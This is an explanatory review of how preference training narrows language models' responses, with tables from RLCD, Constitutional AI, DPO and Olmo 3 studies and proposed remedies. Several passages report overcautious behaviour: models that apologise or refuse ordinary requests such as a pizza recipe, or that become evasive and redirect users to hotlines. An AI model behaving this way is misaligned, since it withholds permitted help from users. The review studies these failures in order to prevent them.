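|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 74.0 | 77.2 | 67.4 | 42.5 |
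| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 74.0 | 71.7 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 76.5 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 80.9 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 76.5 | 79.4 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Story outlines | LLaMA-7B | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| Story outlines | LLaMA-30B | 79.0 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 74.6 |

After training on harmlessness pairs from LLaMA-7B, the RLCD model had a Dist-2 of 42.5, compared with 77.2 for the RLAIF model. Its Dist-1 was 11.0, compared with 25.9, which means that it used about 1,100 different words where the RLAIF model used about 2,600. RLCD's training pairs were as varied in wording as RLAIF's, so the loss of diversity must have occurred when the model learned from them.

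The number of aspects covered by the feedback was a poor guide to how much RLCD narrowed a model's responses. For helpfulness, RLCD used only one pair of phrases, and the trained models' wording was slightly more varied than the untrained model's. For harmlessness, it used 16 pairs, some of which also mentioned helpfulness or honesty, and the wording became less varied. Which aspect the feedback targeted mattered more, as the example of the refusal would suggest.

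Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to refusals, which were often correct but repetitively worded. Judging by its sample responses, they consider the model far from completely collapsed. The measure may also exaggerate the problem. It cuts each response to 20 words, which gives stock openings a lot of weight and ignores much of what follows, since these responses averaged 67 tokens. As with the training pairs, the score mainly reflects variety across prompts and is a poor guide to whether the model would answer the same question in different ways.

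The responses also became more uniform in length. In the harmlessness task, the standard deviation fell from 89 tokens in the untrained model to 29 in the RLCD model trained on LLaMA-7B's pairs, although the average length barely changed. In the helpfulness task, it fell from 106 to 49 while the average rose, but the wording did not become repetitive.

The version trained on LLaMA-30B's harmlessness pairs had a Dist-2 of 68.8, only a little below RLAIF's. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two versions. The smaller model may have responded to the positive prompts with more stock refusals, or the two training runs may have used different settings, since the team chose the combination of penalty strength and number of steps that earned the most reward. This can favour a narrow model, because collapsing onto a high-scoring reply raises the average reward.

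The DPO formula for π* given earlier suggests that the number of training steps mattered a great deal. With an ideal reward of log P₊ − log P₋, the best model weights each response by P₊/P₋ raised to the power 1/β. The strongest penalty Yang and colleagues tried was β = 0.032, which makes the exponent about 31. If a response were twice as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one, its weight would be multiplied by more than two billion. Real reward models can give scores that are much less spread out, but the models in the table were probably still far from their optimum, so stopping early probably protected their variety more than the penalty did. The story outlines fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues trained the outline models for only 20 steps because both RLCD and RLAIF got worse with more, and they mention mode collapse as an example of what went wrong.

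Some narrowing also occurs without a reward. Context distillation only trains a model to imitate the responses to the positive prompts, but its harmlessness models had a Dist-2 of about 67, compared with 74 for the untrained model. When LLaMA-30B generated the pairs, context distillation reduced variety slightly more than RLCD did.

GPT-4's comparisons did not reveal the repetition, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the RLCD model with a Dist-2 of 42.5 to RLAIF on both harmlessness and helpfulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes collapse in general as repetition with no loss of quality, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why ordinary tests miss it. A test that scores one response at a time can't show that the model gives the same response to everyone. The average reward even rises, so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well.

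### Rewards that leave out helpfulness

The clearest description of collapse in Yang and colleagues' paper concerns RLAIF, not RLCD. The RLAIF model whose LLaMA-30B judge was given worked examples, written by Bai and colleagues for harmlessness comparisons, kept apologising. The paper prints its replies to five conversations. One user wanted Eminem's phone number, one wanted to break into a storage shed, one asked for insults about Filipinos and one mentioned only taking a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta. All four received nearly the same reply, "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure how I can help with that", followed by an offer to ask some questions. The fifth user wanted a pizza recipe, and the model replied only that it knew how to make a pizza but that it would take a long time.

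Without the worked examples, the same training did not produce this collapse. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which were all about harmlessness, weakened the effect of the judge's written principles, several of which were also about helpfulness. The examples also raised the reward model's agreement with people on harmlessness from below chance to above it, so the reward model may have become more consistent in rewarding a reply that is always harmless. If so, improving a judge's accuracy on one aspect can make the trained model narrower. Yang and colleagues did not report a diversity score for this model, so the evidence for its collapse is the replies they printed and their description of those replies.

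RLCD's four phrase pairs that focused only on harmlessness, not helpfulness, led to irrelevant replies. When the earlier conversation is offensive, a meaningless reply is an easy way to avoid adding to the harm. These pairs also did not make the model more harmless than the original prompts did. GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those of untrained LLaMA-7B in 80.8% of comparisons, compared with 82.8% for the original prompts.

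This experiment is weaker evidence of narrowing than the repeated apology. Irrelevant replies can differ greatly from one another, and Yang and colleagues measured neither their variety nor how often they occurred. They describe a loss of relevance, an aspect the prompts no longer encouraged.

A larger experiment at Anthropic shows a model changing during training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list. A judge used it to label 97,706 pairs of responses, mostly to questions about what an AI system wants or would do. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels alone and another on the same labels plus 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then used each reward model to train the same 175-billion-parameter assistant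 for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with the same prompts.

Without the helpfulness comparisons, the model worked well until about step 250 and then became evasive. Kundu and colleagues followed its answers to the question of whether it would choose immortality or limitless power:

| Step | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality and argues for it |
| 100 | Chooses immortality, warns that power is dangerous, and notes that there is no right answer |
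| 250 | Declines to choose and says that such questions are best left to humans |
| 400 | Declines, and recommends family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counsellors |
| 500 | Declines, and offers information about counselling and mental health support |

By the end of training, the model often began its replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". It at first suggested pranks when asked what it would do if it were invisible in a high school for a day, but at step 500 it offered to share support hotline details.

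Crowdworkers who compared the models found this one less and less helpful. At step 250 it was as harmless as a model trained with the usual Constitutional AI principles. Its harmlessness ratings then fell too, because the crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive replies when both responses were harmless. The model trained with helpfulness comparisons did not become evasive.

This comparison supports the idea that feedback on a second aspect can keep a generic reply from earning the highest reward, an explanation Kundu and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. The two reward models also differed in other ways: the second had twice as much data and was trained on yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities. But half of the reinforcement learning prompts in both runs were ordinary requests for help, so varied prompts were not enough to prevent evasiveness when the reward model had no helpfulness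 data.

The principle of doing what is best for humanity was broad and could include giving useful answers, but the questions in the comparison data mostly tested for troubling traits such as a desire for power. A disclaimer is a safe answer to all of these questions. Both the principle and the comparison pairs affect what a reward model learns, so a broad principle applied to one kind of question may work like feedback on a single aspect.

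Kundu and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness but not diversity. In their samples, answers from the end of training shared openings and advice, but we can't tell from them how many kinds of answer the model had lost.

### Boilerplate despite helpfulness data

A model can still give stock replies when its training rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness. The reward model in Constitutional AI learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness alongside its harmlessness labels, but Bai and colleagues found that too much training made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add the same reassurance, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to provocative prompts.

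In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model answers the question by rejecting the idea and explaining why racism is unjust. It then adds text that would fit almost any sensitive conversation, telling the user that they are valued and worthy exactly as they are and offering to listen. This narrowing is milder than a repeated refusal, because only part of each response is repetitive.

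Bai and colleagues had seen a more serious version of this problem in an earlier assistant trained on human labels. It answered many sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable question it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who labelled its data had preferred evasive responses to harmful requests, so the reward model gave those responses higher scores. Human labels on harmlessness can therefore favour generic replies, as AI labels can.

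When Bai and colleagues' judge model generated reasoning before its verdict, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Without a limit on these, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better, which fits the formula for π*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 and a 60% label to only 0.4, and smaller score differences mean less narrowing at the same β.

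Bai and colleagues described the boilerplate but did not count how often it appeared, and they said their adjustments "qualitatively" seemed to make responses more diverse. Of these harmlessness experiments, only RLCD's measured the trained models' variety directly, using Dist-n scores.

### Overshooting on one feature

Training on one aspect can also push a single feature of the responses, such as length, too far. This overshoot can happen without narrowing, and narrowing can happen without overshoot. A model might write ten essays that are each five times too long but as varied as before, or it might give the same sensible two-line answer every time.

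Geng and colleagues produced an example of this narrowing while testing the delta learning hypothesis. They used the number of bold section headings, which a program could count. Every prompt ended with a request to include bolded sections, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with an exact number of them. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples, either by imitation or with DPO.

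| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training on a preference for three headings over two raised the average number of headings to 81.1. In the sample response Geng and colleagues printed, the model had turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels almost eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had hardly any effect, so the preference for three over two must have caused the change.

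No response in the winning pairs had more than three headings, so the data contained no evidence that 80 headings were better than three. The model extrapolated from the one difference in the data. A few pairs in which a response with too many headings lost might have prevented this overshoot. Narrowing towards a refusal, however, can happen even if the reward model scores every response correctly for harmlessness, so more accurate scores would not prevent it.

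Imitation can also overshoot. The model trained on responses with nine headings produced almost 25, but it exceeded its examples by far less than DPO did, and the other two imitation runs reduced the number of headings towards the number in the data. All the prompts asked for bold sections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also add so many headings when a prompt doesn't mention them. Geng and colleagues counted headings but did not measure diversity. The text between the headings may have remained varied, although a response with so many headings is hard to read.

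Cheng and colleagues accidentally caused a more ordinary overshoot in CantoneseLLM v2. When choosing preference pairs, they gave credit for length and also required the preferred response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. Their formula did not reward following instructions.

The damage appeared in a multiple-choice test where the models had to reply with only the letter of the correct option. Before fine-tuning, 99% of answers were a bare letter. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced this to 70%, and DPO on the selected pairs reduced it to 10%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the second drop to how they chose the pairs. On a set of 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89.29% to 77.38%, or ten fewer correct answers. The scoring program read the option from the start of each response, and 29 responses didn't begin with one.

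The overall results did not show this problem. DPO raised the smaller model's average benchmark score from 49.0 to 59.2 and the larger model's from 61.9 to 64.2, because both models reasoned more successfully. Cheng and colleagues warn that the true scores are higher by an unknown amount, since the program marked some correct answers as wrong.

A measure of diversity would not have revealed the failure either. The test required answers with almost no variety, and a model that adds an explanation to each letter will use many more distinct words than one that replies "B". Cheng and colleagues found the problem by checking whether the responses followed the instruction.

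## Other causes of lost diversity, and ways to preserve it

A reward for harmlessness alone can push a model towards one safe reply, but models also lose variety without single-aspect training. Some of that loss happens before developers use any preference labels.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of answers after each training stage in three versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The Think version reasons before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. The SBERT score measures how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The table shows how it changed at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's score, averaged over 15 tasks.

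| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning to imitate example answers. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all 2.3 million examples, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this made the examples too uniform. The Instruct model was fine-tuned from Think after this loss, but its 2.2 million examples came from more sources. It regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.

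DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Neither version's pairs targeted a single aspect. Think learned from the size-labelled pairs described earlier, and Instruct from a similar set with judge-labelled pairs and longer conversations added. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much variety each model had before DPO, since Think had little left to lose. The two versions ended up about equally narrow, so the loss at one stage does not reliably predict how much variety that stage would remove from another model.

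RL-Zero may have kept so much variety because it learned so little. On a set of school mathematics problems, its variants were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. Dang and colleagues proved that training without a KL penalty eventually ends in a single good response. RL-Zero had no KL penalty, but its training may have stopped long before that point.

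Some of the lost variety consisted of incorrect answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all responses with the loss among correct ones. For one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct programs, compared with 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions about format. Think's variety fell by 78% on prompts from PRISM, one of its largest losses. Many of these prompts concern contested values and have no single correct answer.

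### Labels that favour familiar text

Even when people's preferences cover every relevant aspect, they can make a model's responses less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and others (a different team from the one that studied values). Annotators tended to prefer the response to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, even when both were equally correct. Zhang's team called this typicality bias.

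The formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows what this bias would do. Suppose that people's scores equal a response's true quality, r(y), plus α log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

Diversity can fall even if the refusal and the three answers to the invented question about a noisy neighbour are all equally good. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 3. Answer A, the friendly talk, rises from 40% to 56%, while answer C, the call to the police, falls from 20% to 7%. The effective number of responses drops from 3.3 to 2.4.

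AI judges have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that they prefer a typical AI style in creative writing. Its own main finding is that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their taste as judges. Using each newly trained model as a judge should therefore not make the bias much worse.

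Labels from contrasting prompts should avoid at least part of this bias. Their ideal score, log P₊ − log P₋, cancels anything that makes a response more likely by the same factor under both prompts, including a familiar style. The bias could still return if the positive prompt favors a stock kind of good answer.

### Collapse despite accurate ranking

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme failure, in which a model repeats one token or the forms of one word. It occurred in 14 of the 17 families of pretrained models they tested. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. The trained model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 new lists. But when asked to write, it almost always repeated "textt", a fragment to which the pretrained model had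 assigned a very low probability.

The cause lies in the model's hidden states, the vectors from which it calculates the probability of each next token. During training, nearly the same vector built up in the hidden states for preferred and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, this shared vector lowered the log probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token, but it changed the difference between them by at most 2.7 in an average list. Because a ranking loss depends on the difference between two responses' scores, it did little to stop the shared vector from growing.

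A token can take over once the shared vector raises its score by more than the gap between it and the pretrained model's top-scoring token. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the vector to an untrained copy of the model, which then collapsed in the same way. Adding random vectors of the same length did not cause the collapse. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the vector's effect on the token scores stopped the repetition on all 60 prompts they tried.

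The driving lists ranked responses on a single aspect, but Llama-2 also collapsed on UltraFeedback, which covers several. The form of the loss mattered more than the number of aspects. Li and colleagues' main loss keeps increasing the preferred response's lead until it reaches about 42 in log probability per token. Ordinary DPO largely stops at about 0.3, because it sums the scores over the whole response. The DPO models did not collapse even with three times the usual training, so the collapse probably doesn't explain the narrowing in ordinary DPO experiments.

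Across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback, models with higher ranking accuracy tended to write worse responses, as judged by an independent reward model. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with how often the reward model preferred the trained model's responses to the pretrained model's.

Li and colleagues prevented the collapse by excluding the shared vector from part of the loss and adding a penalty on its size or its effect on token scores. In four models, no token came to dominate, even with three times the usual amount of training. Ranking accuracy was 94% to 96%. In the three models they compared with untreated runs, accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points. Up to about 12% of responses were still repetitive or otherwise degenerate.

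### Imitation can increase variety too

The losses in Olmo 3 might suggest that fine-tuning on examples always narrows a model. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by comparing models with the people they were supposed to imitate. They used the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

The ratio R is the model's C divided by the human C. The model's answers are less varied than people's when R is above 1, and more varied when it is below 1. Suppose that people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers to a survey question, which gives a C of 0.38. A model that splits 80%, 15% and 5% has a C of 0.665 and an R of 1.75, while one that chooses almost evenly has an R of about 0.88.

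Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers, the ratios for all four came close to 1 on every survey. For programming problems, they used a version of R based on how similar the programs' structures were. The models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, which moved both the low and high ones towards 1.

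They also prove that the human and model values of C differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, C can be off by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as their source. This also holds for a narrow source, such as the two models that wrote Think's examples.

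Developers can preserve variety by training the model to imitate example answers from many people or many different models. The examples have to be good as well as varied, because imitation doesn't teach the model to improve on them.

### Variety among adequate responses

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object to measuring variety without quality, since random text would get a very high score. They count only the different responses that meet a standard. If a model writes K responses to a prompt, its score is

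number of different adequate responses / K

For programming, they wrote 108 tasks that specified the program's input but left its purpose open. A program was adequate if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs.

By this measure, models trained on preferences produced more varied output than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The improvement was large for reinforcement learning, but for DPO alone it was too small to distinguish from chance. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, the preference-trained models produced more repetitive output.

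A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. One model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 are different, for a score of 0.25. Another model also writes 32, of which 28 work but only 14 are different, for a score of 0.44. The second model gives the user more distinct working programs, even though half of its working programs are duplicates. Karouzos and colleagues also found narrowing among correct answers, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

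For stories, Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rate quality and similarity, both from 0 to 1, and scored each pair of stories as

quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

Preference training also increased this score, but better writing can raise the score even when the stories are less varied. For example, two mediocre stories with qualities of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.2, while two good stories with qualities of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32. When the quality ratings were left out, the preference-trained models' stories were more alike than those of the fine-tuned models.

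This matters for judging RLCD's harmlessness model, because some of the variety it lost must have been abuse and bad advice, which nobody would want to preserve. But the result depends on what counts as adequate. If harmlessness is the only standard, a refusal to give a pizza recipe counts as adequate, and the measure won't reflect the loss of recipes, just as the reward didn't.

### Adding a missing aspect

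If a generic refusal wins because the reward leaves out helpfulness, the obvious remedy is to include it. In the earlier example, the helpfulness scores happened to cancel the differences in harmlessness exactly. Suppose instead that the helpfulness scores are 0 for the refusal, 0.8 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.9 for C, and that the reward is the average of the two aspects. The table shows the best model at three penalty strengths.

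| Response | Combined score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0% |
| A: friendly talk | 0.8 | 50% | 58% | 93% |
| B: landlord | 0.775 | 34% | 31% | 7% |
| C: police | 0.75 | 15% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Effective number of responses | – | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

With β at 0.05, the refusal almost disappears and the effective number is 2.5, compared with 1.6 when the reward covered only harmlessness. With β at 0.01, the model nearly always gives answer A, although A scores only 0.025 higher than B. Rewarding a second aspect can stop the model from favouring a bad answer, but if the penalty is weak enough, the model will still give one answer almost every time because of a slight advantage.

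Adding helpfulness as a second aspect also reduces the gain in harmlessness. At β = 0.05, average harmlessness falls from 0.97 to 0.75, barely above the 0.735 before training, while average helpfulness rises from 0.11 to 0.83. Developers who want to keep more of the gain in harmlessness have to give harmlessness more weight, which brings the refusal back.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair of responses separately on 12 aspects, including factuality, toxicity, relevance and conciseness, and trained one preference model per aspect. During reinforcement learning, a formula combined the models' scores into one reward. Human raters preferred the resulting Llama-2-7B model by a wide margin over one trained with a single preference model based on the general principles that Bai and colleagues had written.

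Williams tried several ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the median, the lowest score and the geometric mean. Their win rates differed by no more than chance would explain. The choice could matter more for diversity. If the reward in the neighbour example is the lower of each response's two scores, A gets 0.8, B gets 0.7 and C gets 0.6, so the rewards differ as much as the harmlessness scores do. At β = 0.05, A's share is then 89% and the effective number is 1.5, compared with 2.5 when the reward is the average. Williams did not measure diversity, so it is unclear whether the choice would have this effect in real models.

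Separate preference models make the weights easy to change. For example, Williams found that a developer could change the weight on sycophancy (flattering agreement) without collecting new labels. But the method needs 12 comparisons for every pair, and its advantage over a single preference model shrank as the trained models got larger.

A developer using contrasting prompts could write phrase pairs for each aspect and train a separate reward model on each set of labels. Naming several aspects in one instruction, as RMBoost does, is simpler, but how much each aspect counts then depends on the model.

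### Broader principles and softer labels

Bai and colleagues already had helpfulness labels when their assistant began adding the same reassurance to its replies, so they needed other remedies. They rewrote some of the judge's principles to discourage accusatory responses and overreactions. This addressed the cause directly, because the old wording had encouraged the judge to pick the sterner reply. Someone first had to notice the habit, as with the polite openings that Yang and colleagues removed from RLCD's prompts.

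Drawing from 16 principles also made the preference model's scores more robust than using only one. In an earlier stage, where the model revised its own harmful responses, the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to produce more varied revisions, but they did not measure variety.

Their third remedy was to make the labels less certain. They tried limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped only slightly, before settling on the limit of 40% to 60% described earlier. When the judge gave a verdict without reasoning first, labels that kept its probabilities worked much better than labels of 1 or 0.

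RLCD labels every pair as certain, so a developer could try the same remedy by training towards 60% instead of 100%, which is label smoothing with ε = 0.4. However, this gives clear and doubtful cases the same label. Less certain labels also lead to smaller score differences and less improvement at the same β, so some of the gain in variety may come from training that changes the model less.

### Penalties and rewards that protect variety

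Strengthening the ordinary KL penalty is the simplest way to keep a model's responses varied, but it also holds back improvement. Changing the kind of penalty is another option. The usual one, known as reverse KL, averages over the responses that the trained model gives, so dropping a response costs little. Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses:

Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

If answer C falls from 20% to 0.1%, its term in this sum is 1.06, and the term grows without limit as C approaches zero. The best model under a forward KL penalty has the form

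π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the neighbour example with harmlessness as the only aspect and β at 0.05, the refusal gets 82% and C gets 2.5%. Under the ordinary penalty, they got 86% and 0.1%. Forward KL preserves rare answers much better, but it can't stop a reward with a missing aspect from favouring the refusal.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) compared several penalties in DPO. Reverse KL usually matched people's preferences best, but the other penalties preserved more variety.

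Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the reward instead. Their method adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar text. A small network tries to predict the model's next hidden state from its current one and the token it has just chosen. The total reward for token t is

r_t = e_t + η c_t

where e_t is the usual reward with its KL penalty, η is a small weight, and c_t is the bonus. If the model chose its most likely token, the bonus is zero. Otherwise, it is half the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. The network keeps learning during training, so text that the model produces often becomes predictable and earns less.

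Sun and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to follow UltraFeedback's instructions. They sampled ten responses to each prompt. The table shows two of the eight cases. The second column of figures gives the average similarity in meaning between responses, so lower values mean more varied responses.

| Model and task | Training | Distinct word sequences | Similarity | Reward |
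|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, summaries | Fine-tuning only | 40.4% | 0.538 | −0.52 |
| Gemma-2B, summaries | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.3% | 0.702 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2B, summaries | With the bonus | 28.4% | 0.672 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B, instructions | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 0.638 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-7B, instructions | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 0.730 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-7B, instructions | With the bonus | 26.5% | 0.686 | 0.62 |

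The bonus recovered 37% of the variety in wording that Gemma-2B's summaries had lost, but only 18% of the lost variety in meaning. Across all eight cases, it recovered between 6% and 48% of the lost variety in meaning, and the gains were smaller for summaries. The bonus rewards unfamiliar text, so a model can earn some of it by rephrasing the same idea.

The bonus appears to reduce quality little, if at all. The average reward changed by between −0.03 and +0.16, and GPT-4 gave all four models slightly higher scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat models. The MT-Bench results are better evidence, because Sun and colleagues measured reward with the same reward model they had used in training. But when they made every token in Gemma-2B's summaries eligible for the bonus, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and variety hardly changed.

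*Diverse Preference Optimization* leaves the reward alone and changes which responses go into the training pairs. The method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses with scores near the top into one group and those with scores near the bottom into another. A threshold, ρ, sets how near they have to be.
3. Choose the most unusual response in the top group as the preferred one.
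4. Choose the most ordinary response in the bottom group as the rejected one.

To find an unusual response, the method can take the one with the lowest probability under the model or have a language model choose. With ρ at 0%, the method pairs the best response with the worst, and with ρ at 50% it considers every response.

In the neighbour example, the combined scores run from 0.5 to 0.8. If ρ is 20% of that range, the top group contains every response scoring at least 0.74, which includes all three answers. C is the least likely of them, so DivPO uses C as the preferred response and the refusal as the rejected one. The usual method would use A as the preferred response, which scores 0.05 higher than C. A larger ρ admits more unusual responses to the top group, but also worse ones.

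DivPO can't make up for an aspect that the reward leaves out. If the reward covers only harmlessness, the refusal scores 1.0 and the next best response scores 0.8. With ρ at 20%, the refusal is the only response in the top group. Raising ρ to 50% adds answer A to the group, but DivPO still chooses the refusal because the starting model gives it a probability of only 5%. Developers therefore need to correct the reward before they add a preference for unusual responses.

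### Asking for several answers at once

Users can sometimes recover variety without retraining the model. Raising the sampling temperature is easy and makes unlikely tokens more common, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that it increases incoherence more than novelty. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off Think's reasoning, its answers did not become more varied overall, and its accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tasks.

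*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents verbalized sampling as a way to counter typicality bias. The user asks for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

Asking a model to give probabilities with its answers may add little to their diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for these probabilities, with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers when it gave probabilities and 92.4% when it didn't. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without them. Asking for a list is therefore a reasonable first step for a user who wants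 ideas, though it produces more text than the user may need and doesn't help people who ask only once.

### Labels that allow more than one winner

A preference pair must have a winner, even if both responses are good. To study what this hides, Chua, Lee and colleagues (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to questions where people's backgrounds might affect what they consider a good answer. One example is when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

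For each of 107 prompts, three people marked three responses as acceptable or not, and could accept all or none. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority support. Keeping only the most popular response would have discarded the others. It would have selected the response in the third position for only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted that response for 73.

People accepted 65% of all responses. If each verdict had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, which is close to the observed 79%. The 79% is therefore evidence that people were willing to accept several responses, but not that they agreed on which ones. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence that some of the discarded responses had merit. For instance, one participant group accepted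 both practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work and a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

Chua and colleagues offer a diagnosis and no new training method. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends a simple change to how developers collect labels, which is to let annotators answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. Developers could also let them mark two acceptable responses as a tie. If z is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

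−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)

This is lowest when z is 0, so training moves the two scores closer together. If A, B and C tie and all beat the refusal, the best model under the ordinary KL penalty gives the three answers in their original proportions, however weak the penalty is.

Ties lower the average score when one acceptable response is better than another. With the combined scores from the neighbour example, giving the three answers in their original proportions earns an average of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for always giving A. The loss is small here, but it grows if annotators accept responses of very different quality.

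RLCD produces no ties, because it always labels the response from the positive prompt as better. A developer could add ties by sampling two responses from the positive prompt and labelling them as equally good, though Yang and colleagues did not try this. Training on these pairs would make the reward model less likely to score one good response far above another. But the positive prompt does not prevent every bad response, so a developer would need to check the pairs before using them.
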